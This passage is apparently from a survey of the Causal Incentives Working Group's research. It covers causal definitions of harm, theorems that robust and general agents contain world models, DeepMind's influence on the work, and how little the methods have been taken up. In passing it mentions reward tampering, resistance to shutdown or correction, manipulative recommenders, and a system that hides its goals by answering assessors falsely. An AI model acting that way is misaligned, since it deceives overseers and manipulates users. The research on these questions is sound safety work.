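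Penalising risk doesn't solve the problem either. In another example, an assistant manages Alice's investment and could make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant penalised for variation in returns never makes the trade. It shrinks or cancels her investment instead, because it treats ordinary market losses as though it had caused them.

They also applied their definition to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Compared with the dose that has the greatest average effect, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how a patient would have responded to a different dose, which researchers cannot observe in any trial.

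A trial couldn't distinguish the two treatments for the imaginary disease either. With both, 50% of untreated patients would survive and 80% of treated ones would, which is compatible with a treatment that harms anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels, about associations, interventions and counterfactuals, and questions about harm are at the third. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) shows that, under further assumptions, it is still possible to estimate harm from data, or at least bound it.

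### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

An agent might need causal knowledge to do its job well. Richens and Everitt studied an agent that makes a single decision in an environment with several variables. The decision affects the agent's utility but not the environment, just as a doctor's diagnosis doesn't change which disease a patient has. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable, shifting its value or adding noise to it, and tells the agent what changed. The agent must then choose a policy without retraining.

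An agent's regret is the gap between the expected utility it achieves and the best achievable. The theorem assumes that regret is at most δ after every change σ of this kind, including random mixtures of changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\geq\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \delta$$

where both sides refer to the changed environment. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to learn.

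If δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the whole causal graph upstream of the utility and all its probabilities. If δ is small, they determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ, and the recovered graph may lack some weak arrows. The theorem covers almost all environments, except finely balanced ones, such as those where one variable changes how much another fluctuates but not its average, and only the average matters to the agent. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can keep its regret low after any such change.

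The recovery method watches only the agent's decisions, although the graph may include many variables that nobody can observe.

### A doctor and two hidden diseases

In one of the paper's examples, a doctor decides whether to prescribe a painkiller to patients who may have either, both or neither of two diseases, X and Y. Neither the doctor nor an observer can see who has which disease. The painkiller's net value, in invented numbers, is −3 for a patient with neither disease, −1 with X alone, +1 with Y alone and +3 with both. The observer knows these values and wants to find out whether one disease causes the other.

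Suppose a share q of patients has been given disease X, and Y then develops in them or not as it naturally would. The other patients have been cured of both diseases. The doctor knows all this but has to treat everyone the same way. When q is small, most patients are healthy and the doctor prescribes nothing. As q rises, the doctor eventually switches to prescribing. If the switch comes at q = 0.6, the two options must be equally good at that point, so the average value G of the painkiller to a patient with induced X satisfies

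$$0.6\,G + 0.4 \times (-3) = 0, \qquad \text{so } G = 2.$$

If a share p of those patients has Y, then G = 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1, so p is 0.75. The observer runs three more tests in the same way.

| What happens to a share q of patients | The other patients | Doctor switches at | Value of G | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They get X | Cured of both | 0.60 | +2 | 75% have Y |
| They lose X | Given both | 0.75 | −1 | 50% have Y |
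| They get Y | Cured of both | 0.60 | +2 | 50% have X |
| They lose Y | Given both | 0.60 | −2 | 50% have X |

Changing X affects how many patients have Y, but changing Y has no effect on X. The arrow therefore runs from X to Y.

A doctor with the wrong causal model couldn't pass. Suppose the doctor had studied the same patient records but believed that Y causes X. They would expect 62.5% of patients to have Y, the natural rate, whatever happened to X, so they would switch at 0.67 in the first test. If q were 0.65, they would withhold a painkiller that was worth prescribing.

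If the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.3, the switching points are less informative. From the first two rows, the observer can tell only that 62.5% to 87.5% of patients with induced X have Y, compared with 40% to 60% of those cured of X. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still infer the arrow. With a regret of up to 0.6, the ranges would overlap and the observer couldn't be sure.

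For larger graphs, the method starts with the variables that directly affect utility and works upstream. Each step uses interventions that leave only one unknown probability to solve for.

Richens and Everitt tested the two-variable method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. When regret could be up to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method found the correct arrow about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They simulated the agents by calculating the best decisions and adding mistakes within the regret limit, so the experiment did not test whether trained systems are this robust.

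The theorem also limits what training can achieve. It is often impossible to tell from records of symptoms and diagnoses which causes which. In that case, no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret after every change to the symptoms or diagnoses from those records alone, unless it builds in an assumption that happens to be right.

### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models*, by Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Everitt, gives a formal argument that very capable agents can't avoid learning to predict what will happen. This contrasts with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations, because the world is its own best model. Many reinforcement learning systems are "model-free" in a similar sense, since they learn what to do without explicitly learning to make such predictions.

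Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model approximates all these probabilities.

The simplest goals are to reach some state immediately, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine several of these, either in sequence or as alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

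The recovery algorithm gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot knows that a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. Its goal is either to press a red button and then push the door ten times with at most k openings, or to press a blue button and then push it ten times with more than k openings. It has to press a button first, so its choice shows which result it is more likely to achieve. The chance of at most six openings is 35%, so a good robot presses blue when k = 6. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so it presses red when k = 7. The algorithm takes the value of k at which the robot switches, here 7, subtracts a half and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch at k = 70 and the estimate would be 0.695.

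Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces a full world model. If $\hat P$ is an estimate and P the true probability, the error satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because each push takes two steps, reaching the door and getting the right result, and the button adds one. For the sticky door and a perfect robot, the bound is then about 0.14. At depth 2,001, it would be below 0.05 even for a robot that succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible robot. An agent therefore needs accurate knowledge to have even modest success at very long tasks.

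The bound is looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If the true probability is 0.001, an estimate from a perfect agent's choices at depth 21 could still be wrong by 0.01, ten times the true value. Someone assessing safety may care most about rare outcomes, and the theorem allows a capable agent to have a poor model of them.

For goals with only one step, n − 1 is zero and the formula gives no bound. The researchers prove that no other method could do better. An agent choosing between two keys only needs to know which is more likely to open the door. If the keys work equally often, either choice is optimal whether they work 1% or 99% of the time, so the choice doesn't rule out any probability. A system trained to optimize only its next step, as in MONA, might perform very well without a world model that anyone could recover from its choices.

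An early version of the paper was titled *General agents need world models*, and later versions changed "need" to "contain". The new title fits the proof better, since a policy could contain a world model without the agent using it to plan.

For their experiment, the researchers generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices, using a simpler version of the algorithm. The table gives the average error for some of these agents.

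| Depth setting | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Longer goals helped much more with the experienced agents, presumably because the others had less accurate knowledge to recover. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average.

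However, these agents worked by estimating a model from their experience and planning with it. The algorithm had no access to that model, so the experiment is a fair test of recovery, but it isn't evidence that model-free training produces a world model. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. In one experiment, a simulated arm learned to reach four target positions without using an explicit model. The researchers recovered a model from the agent's estimates of future reward, and it was good enough to train successful policies for other tasks. Agents that performed better also tended to have more accurate models. But the method needs those internal estimates, which an outside assessor may not be able to see.

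### How much causal knowledge each ability requires

The two theorems recover different amounts of causal knowledge. For example, a heating system might observe a room's temperature and a thermometer reading, which change together at each time step. To reach any goal it can achieve with the heater, it only has to know how the heater affects both, not which one causes the other. But if someone tells it that the thermometer is stuck at 25 degrees, it needs to know that the temperature causes the reading to work out whether the room is still cold.

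| What the agent can do | What its choices reveal | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt to any local change in the environment (Richens and Everitt) | The causal graph upstream of utility, with its probabilities | Counterfactuals |
| Reach many goals of several steps in a fixed environment (*General agents contain world models*) | The probable results of each action | Causal links between variables at the same time step, and counterfactuals |
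| Reach any one-step goal (same paper) | Which action is best | The probabilities |

Adapting to new conditions therefore requires strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals. The 2025 paper calls this a surprising consequence of combining the theorems.

This difference matters for incentive analysis. If a model of the recommender records opinions and clicks at the same time step, the 2025 method can't establish whether opinions affect clicks or, therefore, whether the recommender has an incentive to influence opinions. The method could establish both if the model used shorter steps, with opinions at one step affecting clicks at the next.

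A more basic limitation of the 2024 theorem is its assumption that the agent's decision doesn't affect anything that then affects utility. An instrumental control incentive requires such an effect, so the theorem doesn't cover any system that could have that incentive. The assumption mainly simplified the proofs, and Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version without it, for agents such as factory robots that move around and change the things they work on.

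Other researchers have relaxed the assumptions of the 2025 theorem, which covers only agents that see the whole state of the environment and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions and reduces the number of goals the agent has to be good at. For agents that act at random, the result requires δ to be below one half. An agent could meet a weaker requirement by tossing a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons, because it would still achieve at least half the best chance of success if it then pursued the chosen bet well. Its choice of button would therefore not have to reveal anything. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the guarantee for every goal with one about average performance, which is more realistic for trained systems.

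### Whether the model belongs to the agent

In *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, Dalcy explained the 2024 theorem in detail and raised two main objections. One is that the theorem's agent learns about each change directly, whereas real agents have to notice changes through their ordinary observations. Someone who appears to be one of the paper's authors agreed that this was unnatural but replied that adapting to an unannounced change is strictly harder. An agent that can do that can also adapt to announced changes by ignoring the announcement, so the theorem covers it too.

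Dalcy also objected that "world model" is a misleading term. It suggests a distinct part of the agent's mind that represents the world, but the theorem is only about behaviour. The recovered model also depends on which variables the observer asks about. Dalcy imagined questioning a language model about sodium intake and blood pressure, then about dietary habits and life expectancy. The method would produce two different causal graphs, and neither need resemble how the language model organises its knowledge. Dalcy compared this to a theorem in economics, which shows that people with consistent preferences act as though they were maximising a utility function, but not that they have one in their heads.

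Dalcy's objection is partly about the term "world model", whose meaning *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls "surprisingly ambiguous". The objection may not matter much for drawing an influence diagram, because the diagram has to be right about the world, whatever form the agent's knowledge takes. It matters more for predicting what an agent will do when it is mistaken, since that depends on the agent's own beliefs.

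The 2025 paper suggests that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model instead of the true one, the same algorithm recovers the agent's model. But this assumes that the agent has such a model and usually acts on it, which is part of what an assessor would want to find out.

### From the theorems to real systems

Richens and Everitt suggest that their theorem answers the common complaint that nobody has the causal models needed to apply causal definitions of harm, deception and incentives. They argue that a system capable enough for these definitions to matter has already learned such a model, and that someone could extract it.

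No existing system has low regret after every change to its environment. According to the paper, a system that is robust to fewer changes would probably still reveal part of the graph, but an assessor wouldn't automatically know which part to trust. The assumption of low regret is also hard to check, because measuring an agent's regret after a change requires knowing the best achievable performance after that change. Working that out often requires the causal model the assessor is trying to recover.

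The assessor also has to choose the variables, know the agent's utility function or control its goals, and ask a great many questions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the 2024 method assumes unlimited queries with exact answers. The environment in the 2025 experiment had only 20 states but still required estimating 2,000 transition probabilities. A system with 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10³⁰ states, too many to test one at a time.

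Dalcy suggested describing each change to a language model in words and asking what it would do, which would be much easier than making the change. But the theorems are about agents that perform well when the change actually happens, and a model may answer hypothetical questions differently from how it acts. A system that was hiding its goals could also deliberately give false answers.

Another approach is to look for the world model inside the network. The agent's activations determine its choices, so any information in its policy must be in its activations too. It can still be hard to find, because it may be spread over a huge number of weights in a form that nobody recognises. Among the successes in small cases, Richens and Everitt cite a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its activations, and when they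 altered it, the network's predictions changed to match. However, this represents only the current state of the game, and to draw a causal diagram, an assessor would also need to find out how the network represents each variable's response to changes in the others.

Even a perfectly recovered graph would support only some of the group's methods. An assessor could use it to rule out incentives, because the graphical criteria depend only on the arrows. But measuring harm or an instrumental control incentive requires counterfactuals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* shows that these cannot be determined without further assumptions, even if the method recovers the effect of every action exactly. For example, suppose a medical AI choosing between the two treatments in the harm example adapted perfectly whenever their survival rates changed. An assessor could learn from its choices that each treatment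 has an 80% survival rate, but not that one of them kills people who would otherwise have lived.

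## How lab affiliation affected the choice of problems and venues

University researchers did most of this work with one or two people at DeepMind. A company that builds AI systems might steer such a collaboration towards problems with its own products, or towards the conferences where its staff like to publish. It is hard to tell how much this happened, because the table below has only three papers without a DeepMind author to compare with the rest.

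The table covers the twenty papers on the Causal Incentives Working Group's website and seven later ones by people from the group, most of which are listed in *Tom Everitt*, an online bibliography of Everitt's work. A paper counts as led from DeepMind if its first author worked there, and as mixed if a university researcher was first or joint first author and at least one co-author was at DeepMind. The website doesn't give affiliations, so some labels are inferences from where people worked at the time. The least certain label is for the 2022 paper on delicate variables, whose first author, Sebastian Farquhar, had ties to both Oxford and DeepMind.

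| Year | Problem | Venue | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | What an agent gains from observing or controlling a variable | Preprint | Led from DeepMind |
| 2019 | Drawing proposals for safe AI as diagrams | IJCAI safety workshop | Led from DeepMind |
| 2020 | What an agent can respond to or influence | AAAI safety workshop | Mixed |
| 2021 | Graphical criteria for four kinds of incentive | AAAI | Mixed |
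| 2021 | Learning when people override actions | AAAI | Mixed |
| 2021 | Predicting play in games | AAMAS | Mixed |
| 2021 | Reward tampering | *Synthese* | Led from DeepMind |
| 2021 | Software for analysing diagrams | SciPy | Mixed |
| 2022 | Objectives that protect delicate variables | AAAI | Mixed |
| 2022 | Value of information with several decisions | AAAI | Mixed |
| 2022 | Unfair predictions from fair labels | AAAI | Mixed |
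| 2022 | Harm | NeurIPS | Led from DeepMind |
| 2023 | Shutdown and human control | UAI | Mixed |
| 2023 | Finding agents by experiment | *Artificial Intelligence* | Led from DeepMind |
| 2023 | Causality in games | *Artificial Intelligence* | Mixed |
| 2023 | Games with forgetful agents | TARK | Outside DeepMind |
| 2023 | Deception | NeurIPS | Mixed |
| 2023 | Theories of rational choice | Preprint | Mixed |
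| 2024 | Intention | AAMAS | Mixed |
| 2024 | Causal models in robust agents | ICLR | Led from DeepMind |
| 2024 | Measuring goal-directedness | NeurIPS | Mixed |
| 2024 | Value of information in insoluble diagrams | In review in June 2024 | Outside DeepMind |
| 2025 | Incentives, extended to side effects | *Artificial Intelligence* | Mixed |
| 2025 | Whether language models use their abilities | Preprint | Led from DeepMind |
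| 2025 | World models in general agents | ICML | Led from DeepMind |
| 2025 | Limits of predicting agents | ICML | Led from DeepMind |
| 2026 | When several agents act as one | CLeaR | Outside DeepMind |

In 2021 and 2022 the group published mainly at AAAI, a large conference covering all of AI. Its five papers there all had mixed affiliations. In 2022 its papers began to appear at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the three main machine-learning conferences. DeepMind researchers led four of the six papers at these conferences, and doctoral students at Imperial led the other two.

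The remaining venues mostly match the subjects of the papers. Two of the papers on games went to AAMAS, a conference on systems with several agents, and TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge. Both are natural venues for Wooldridge and Abate, their Oxford co-authors. The paper on shutdown went to UAI, where the group also gave its tutorial. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published three long papers with many definitions and proofs, and *Synthese*, a philosophy journal, published the one on reward tampering. Only two early papers went to workshops on AI safety.

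### Where DeepMind may have had an influence

The early examples would suit a technology company. *Agent Incentives* used a grade predictor that might discriminate and a recommender that might manipulate its users, and Google owns YouTube, one of the world's largest recommenders. The 2019 preprint by Everitt and colleagues, all at DeepMind, mentioned a classifier for job applicants, a question-answering system that might use its answers to influence the world, and an agent playing the Atari game Pong. DeepMind first became famous for reinforcement learning on Atari games.

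This is weak evidence, though. Fairness was already popular with researchers who used causal models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had used manipulative recommenders as an example in a 2019 book that *Agent Incentives* cites. The all-DeepMind preprint also had some university input, since its acknowledgements list Carey, Langlois and Fox for discussions or comments on drafts.

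DeepMind's effect on who was available as a co-author is easier to see. Silvia Chiappa, who worked there and had published on fairness along particular causal pathways, commented on both papers and then co-wrote the one on unfair predictions from fair labels. David Abel, who studies reinforcement learning, co-wrote the 2025 paper on general agents. ML Anthology also lists Richens, Abel and fourteen others on another 2025 paper, which relates an agent's power over its environment to its openness to influence from that environment. A university group could have approached these people too, but Everitt and Richens worked at the same company as them.

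The company also gave some of the research a larger audience. It announced *Discovering Agents* on its blog in August 2022, in the post *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). MacDermott, then a doctoral student at Imperial, was one of the six authors.

DeepMind later became stricter about publishing. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). Research that exposed weaknesses in products had become harder to publish. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. When Nicholas Carlini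 left the company, he complained in *career update* that approval to publish had become considerably harder to get over several years, but he was writing about research on security and privacy.

There is no sign that these rules stopped any of the group's work. Its evaluation of language models came out in the same month as the newspaper report and described failures by Google's Gemini models. The two ICML papers, which followed in June, are abstract theory that offers competitors little to copy. But the table would not show papers that the company blocked, or that researchers never wrote because they expected trouble.

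The best evidence of the lab's influence comes from 2023 onward, when DeepMind's safety researchers described their priorities. *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*, a 2023 overview, included "Causal alignment (led by Tom Everitt)" among the team's projects. It also listed detecting goal-directedness as one way that could help researchers identify dangerous models. The group published its papers on intention and on measuring goal-directedness the following year.

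By late 2024, causal research was a smaller part of DeepMind's safety plan. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) named three "big bets": helping people supervise capable systems, testing for dangerous abilities, and studying models' internal workings. They described the causal research as a long-running stream of work, much of it done with working group members outside DeepMind.

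In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team now focuses "more on landing things in production". They said that it had historically preferred conceptual approaches and avoided Gemini's current priorities, but had recently changed course. In his summary of an interview with Rohin Shah, who leads the alignment work, Robert Wiblin wrote that "the bottleneck is implementation, not ideas."

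The description of the causal research also changed. In 2024 it focused on how understanding incentives could help people design safe systems. In 2026 it focused on what experiments can establish about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, and the stated hope was for "practical tools that can be applied to agentic systems". Recommenders and influence diagrams do not appear in the 2026 description.

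The papers moved in the same direction. DeepMind researchers led three of the four from 2025, on language models, general agents and predicting agents from their behaviour. The fourth, which was mixed, extended the 2021 paper on incentives. The lab's priorities probably contributed to this shift but can't fully explain it. Ward was at Imperial when he led the experiments on GPT-4, and much of the field was turning to language models at the time. Most of the students were also finishing their degrees, which would have reduced the number of mixed papers regardless of DeepMind's priorities. The company's researchers were still publishing theorems about idealised agents in 2025, so the new priorities hadn't ended its theoretical work.

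### Interests that came from elsewhere

Everitt is an author of all fifteen mixed papers, so DeepMind's influence on the university-led work is hard to separate from his own. His earlier publications help separate the two, because he wrote most of them as a doctoral student in Australia. They include a 2015 paper that extends causal and evidential decision theory to sequences of decisions, and papers from 2016 and 2017 on agents that modify their own goals, agents that tamper with their rewards, and the off-switch problem. The group later studied all of these subjects using causal diagrams.

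His venues changed more than his problems did. Four of the papers from 2016 and 2017 appeared at a specialist conference on artificial general intelligence, but none of the papers in the table did. Working at DeepMind may have encouraged him to aim for larger conferences, but so might seniority or better-known co-authors.

Carey also brought the problem of shutdown with him, so the choice of that problem owed little to DeepMind. His paper with Everitt on human control starts from the 2015 work on shutdown by Soares and colleagues at MIRI, where Carey later worked. Carey and Everitt also cite Carey's 2018 paper for the finding that a system learning its goals from a person may ignore a correction if it starts with wrong assumptions about that person. His CV shows that he presented this result at Berkeley and at a conference on AI and ethics in 2018, the year before his first talks on incentives.

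Outside money gave the university researchers some independence. Open Philanthropy funded Carey, and *Agent Incentives* acknowledges a Leverhulme Trust grant and support from NSERC. The separation from DeepMind wasn't complete, since Langlois listed it as an affiliation on that paper alongside the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. Imperial College London had its own interest in the subject, because MacDermott's doctorate was part of a training centre in "Safe and Trusted AI".

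The papers from outside DeepMind are the closest thing to a comparison group. One, which won the best paper award at TARK in 2023, covers strategies and equilibria in games with forgetful agents, and how hard they are to compute. Another continues the search for a complete test for value of information. Both are more abstract than most of the papers with DeepMind and university co-authors, so academics working without DeepMind did not necessarily choose more practical safety problems.

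The third is more directly about safety. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond ask when a group of simple AI systems amounts to a single agent with goals that none of its members has. They use the causal games that Hammond had helped develop, and count a group as an agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. The paper appeared at CLeaR, a conference on causality. It had no DeepMind author, but its safety concern and approach are similar to those of the group's earlier work.

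DeepMind seems to have had little effect on which safety problems the group started with, but more on who was available to work on them and, after 2023, on which kinds of system the group studied. These conclusions rest on three papers, which are too few to settle the matter.

### What peer review rewarded

Academic reviewers may have influenced the work as much as DeepMind did. The group's members don't seem to have written about this, so the evidence is mostly their papers.

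*Agent Incentives* shows that a paper in this area could offer reviewers formal proofs and an explicit comparison with earlier work. The first result in its abstract is that a well-known criterion for value of information is complete. Everitt and colleagues then list their contributions next to earlier work, starting with Ronald Howard's 1966 definition of value of information. They claim the "first correct completeness proof" for one criterion and supply a criterion for value of control to replace an incomplete one. A table in the appendix shows which results were new.

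A proof makes a paper easier to judge, because a reviewer can check it without having an opinion on whether future AI systems will resist shutdown, which experts dispute. A completeness theorem also settles a question for good. The result can also reach readers of the older literature, who may have no interest in AI safety. Most of the paper's examples concern present-day systems, and it discusses long-term risks mainly in one short paragraph about a system that might manipulate its objective or its overseer.

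DeepMind's blog post on *Discovering Agents* begins with the aim of building safe artificial general intelligence, so if the group toned down its long-term concerns in *Agent Incentives*, reviewers are a likelier reason than the company. Toning them down may have mattered less by 2023, when UAI accepted the paper on human control, which opened by asking how people can stay in control of advanced AI.

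The links to older research led the group to discover the mistake in the 1999 proof, and probably helped to bring in specialists such as Sanghack Lee, Carey's later co-author. The group's theoretical work also won recognition. Besides the TARK award, the group received an honourable mention for the outstanding paper award at ICLR in 2024 for the theorem that robust agents learn causal models.

One drawback was that the work took years. The 2019 preprint promised a second part covering several decisions and several agents, but the search for a complete criterion for several decisions was still going on in 2024 and takes up one of the three papers in Carey's thesis. Although the work was difficult, Carey claims in his conclusion only that a complete criterion is "at least mildly relevant to causal approaches to AI safety".

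Peer review doesn't guarantee careful wording either, since ICML published the 2025 paper on general agents under its original, overstated title.

### Starting from tools or from problems

Carey's thesis distinguishes two ways of doing this research. A tool-focused researcher develops incentive concepts and then looks for uses for them. A problem-focused researcher starts from a safety concern, such as whether people can control a system, and uses incentive concepts only where they help. Carey recommends that future work lean towards the problem-focused approach, because many safety questions depend on how strong an incentive is, which the graphical criteria don't measure. He noticed this when working on obedience, vigilance and caution.

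He gives the example of getting an AI system to explain its decisions. A researcher could begin with response incentives and ask which observations or internal weights would change an optimal decision if they were different. The researcher would then need to find out how much each one matters, and also whether the system can explain itself at all, which has little to do with incentives. Someone who started from the tool might stop after the first step.

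The group began closer to the tool-focused end. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that the group would use causal models "to study incentive concepts, and their application to AI safety", putting the concepts first. Peer review plausibly encouraged this, since a new concept with a complete criterion makes a self-contained paper. But Carey doesn't blame reviewers, and there are other explanations. For example, theory needs little computing power and suits doctoral students with a background in mathematics.

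The publication record is also more balanced than this account suggests. Of the fourteen peer-reviewed papers on the website from 2021 to 2023, about half start from a specific problem: reward tampering, people overriding a system, delicate variables, unfair predictions, harm, shutdown or deception. The other half mainly develop concepts, criteria or software. The division is rough, since *Discovering Agents*, for instance, began with a problem in the group's own diagrams. Reviewers at AAAI, NeurIPS, UAI and *Synthese* accepted the problem-focused papers.

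Even these papers usually contained a formal definition and a proof about it. The paper on human control, Carey's example of the problem-focused approach, has a proof but no algorithm that designers could readily use, and UAI still accepted it. Reviewers may therefore have had more influence on when researchers could consider a project finished than on where it started.

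## Uptake of the methods and why the group stayed small

Few people have tried the methods on working systems. In his 2024 thesis, Carey asked why "only a handful" of later works had used incentive concepts in practical experiments. His two examples were the simulated recommender with delicate variables and the test of intention on GPT-4. Everitt co-wrote both papers, so neither example came from outside the group.

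People outside the group had mostly used its ideas in theory rather than in practice. Carey mentions Jørgensen and colleagues, who in 2023 built on the group's models to study when a system has an incentive to be unfair. Jørgensen later worked with Hammond on collective agency. Henry Ashton and Matija Franklin in 2022, and Micah Carroll and colleagues in 2023, suggested using instrumental control incentives to describe and measure manipulation. Carroll and colleagues treated incentives as one of four components of manipulation, along with intent, covertness and harm. In 2024, Lee Sharkey and colleagues proposed that safety auditors could use incentive concepts.

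Koen Holtman, an independent researcher, used the diagrams to design agents that people could correct. In a 2021 paper on what he called counterfactual planning, he drew one diagram of the world the agent learns about and another of the world it plans in. In the second diagram, the agent's current reward function never changes, so the agent gains nothing by resisting or provoking a change to it. The design is close to the group's own remedy for reward tampering, but it is still for a hypothetical system.

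Citations are a poor guide to this kind of use. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes that personal AI assistants should earn computing resources and permissions through verified good work. It cites *Agent Incentives* as "descriptive" analysis of the incentives a system already has, but doesn't use that analysis: "We do not analyse an existing causal graph". Su tests whether an incentive changes what the agent does, which resembles a response incentive, but measures this by experiment. In 240 runs with two language models, motivating language in the prompt had no detectable effect on success, while allocating more computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. A diagram with arrows from both the wording and the resources to the agent's behaviour couldn't have shown which of them mattered.

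More recent outside work, including papers by Ceriscioli and Mohan and by Cifuentes, has extended the theorems about world models. These researchers have used the group's results mainly to prove further ones.

The diagrams were still in use in 2025, mostly among people with ties to the group. Arb Research lists a paper from that year by Jack Foxabbott, Rohan Subramani and Ward on influence diagrams for several agents that have beliefs about one another's beliefs. The MONA researchers applied the criterion for instrumental control incentives after discussing it with Everitt.

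It is unclear how many people use PyCID. The group's website links to the code but gives no figures for downloads or users. Companies could also draw incentive diagrams for their own products without publishing them, so the published record may understate the method's use.

### Obstacles to practical use

Carey thinks uptake has been low partly because people need to know enough about a system's causal structure to apply the criteria, though they don't always need a complete model. Suppose a company wants to use a path-specific objective to train its recommender not to manipulate users' preferences. If the recommender has its own causal model of the manipulation, the company could use that model to train it to ignore the effect. Otherwise, the company needs to know how users' preferences would develop naturally, so that it can train the recommender to cater to those preferences.

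The methods are difficult to apply. Carey points out that most leading systems don't use causal models and that data on users may be expensive. Farquhar and colleagues avoided these difficulties in their experiment because they had programmed the simulated users and could rerun the simulation under a different policy.

Carey considers whether Richens and Everitt's theorem could help, but real systems are less robust than the theorem assumes. Designers may also be unable to read or change what a system knows. He suggests testing whether leading systems have causal models and looking for better ways to extract those models.

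The strength of an incentive is also hard to measure, because the definitions rely on the "cross-world" comparisons described earlier. The same is true of impact incentives, which Carey's thesis adds to cover side effects. An agent's own causal model may not help, since the agent has little reason to learn about combinations of events that can't occur together. Carey recommends either making further assumptions or finding definitions that are easier to test. The behavioural test of intention is a step in this direction.

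Finally, a safer design may perform worse than the original. The redesigned recommender and MONA both did well at their intended tasks in experiments. Users would benefit from the redesigned recommender, but a company that makes money from clicks would lose the clicks it had gained by changing their opinions.

These reasons explain why few people have built systems with the group's objectives. They explain less well why few diagrams of real products have been published, because a designer can draw one without any user data. A likelier reason is that designers often can't act on what they learn from a diagram. If a diagram shows that a recommender might have an incentive to change opinions, but not how strong the incentive is, the designer may reasonably run an experiment instead.

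### Conceptual clarification as the aim

A reader of the *Discovering Agents* post, using the name Algon, asked the researchers about adoption. Algon had looked into influence diagrams a couple of years earlier and found that working out a causal graph for an agent and its environment took a lot of effort. Kenton suggested merging variables to keep the graph small. Everitt replied that the main value of the paper, and of the group's other work on influence diagrams, was "conceptual clarification". He said that influence, incentives and agency are all causal ideas, and that he wanted to clarify how they relate and what follows from them. He said it was "almost irrelevant" whether anyone had practical algorithms for causal inference.

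By this standard, the work should be judged on whether its definitions have helped people notice mistakes or settle disagreements, not on the number of experiments. The definitions have helped in some cases. *Discovering Agents* explained what was wrong with the actor-critic diagram and exposed a flaw in the group's own proposal for a safer recommender. The MONA researchers used a diagram to show how approval based on later outcomes would bring the unwanted incentive back, and an experiment confirmed that this could happen.

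Carey also judged that his thesis had succeeded in making safety questions clearer and better organised. His main example is the paper on delicate variables, which described worries about users' preferences and about training data in the same terms, and grouped several existing remedies as path-specific objectives. He called the application to safe design a "partial success at this stage".

The evidence is less favourable on whether the group's clarifications reached the people who were confused. In its 2025 review, Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers were working on detecting lies and deception in AI models. Some defined deception in terms of intent, while others asked only whether a model states something it believes to be false. One criticism in the review was that nobody could say whether a model playing the part of a liar intends to deceive. Ward,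 Everitt and their co-authors had published a formal definition of deception two years earlier, with intention as one of its conditions. Either their definition was not widely known among these researchers, or it didn't settle the question for those who knew of it.

Everitt's standard is also easy to meet, because almost any precise definition clarifies something. A more demanding test is whether researchers outside the group now make different decisions because of the definitions. Holtman's designs meet that test, and so do the extensions of the world-model theorems, if choosing what to prove counts as a decision. There is no public example of a company without ties to the group changing a product because of an incentive diagram.

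### Outside estimates of the group's size

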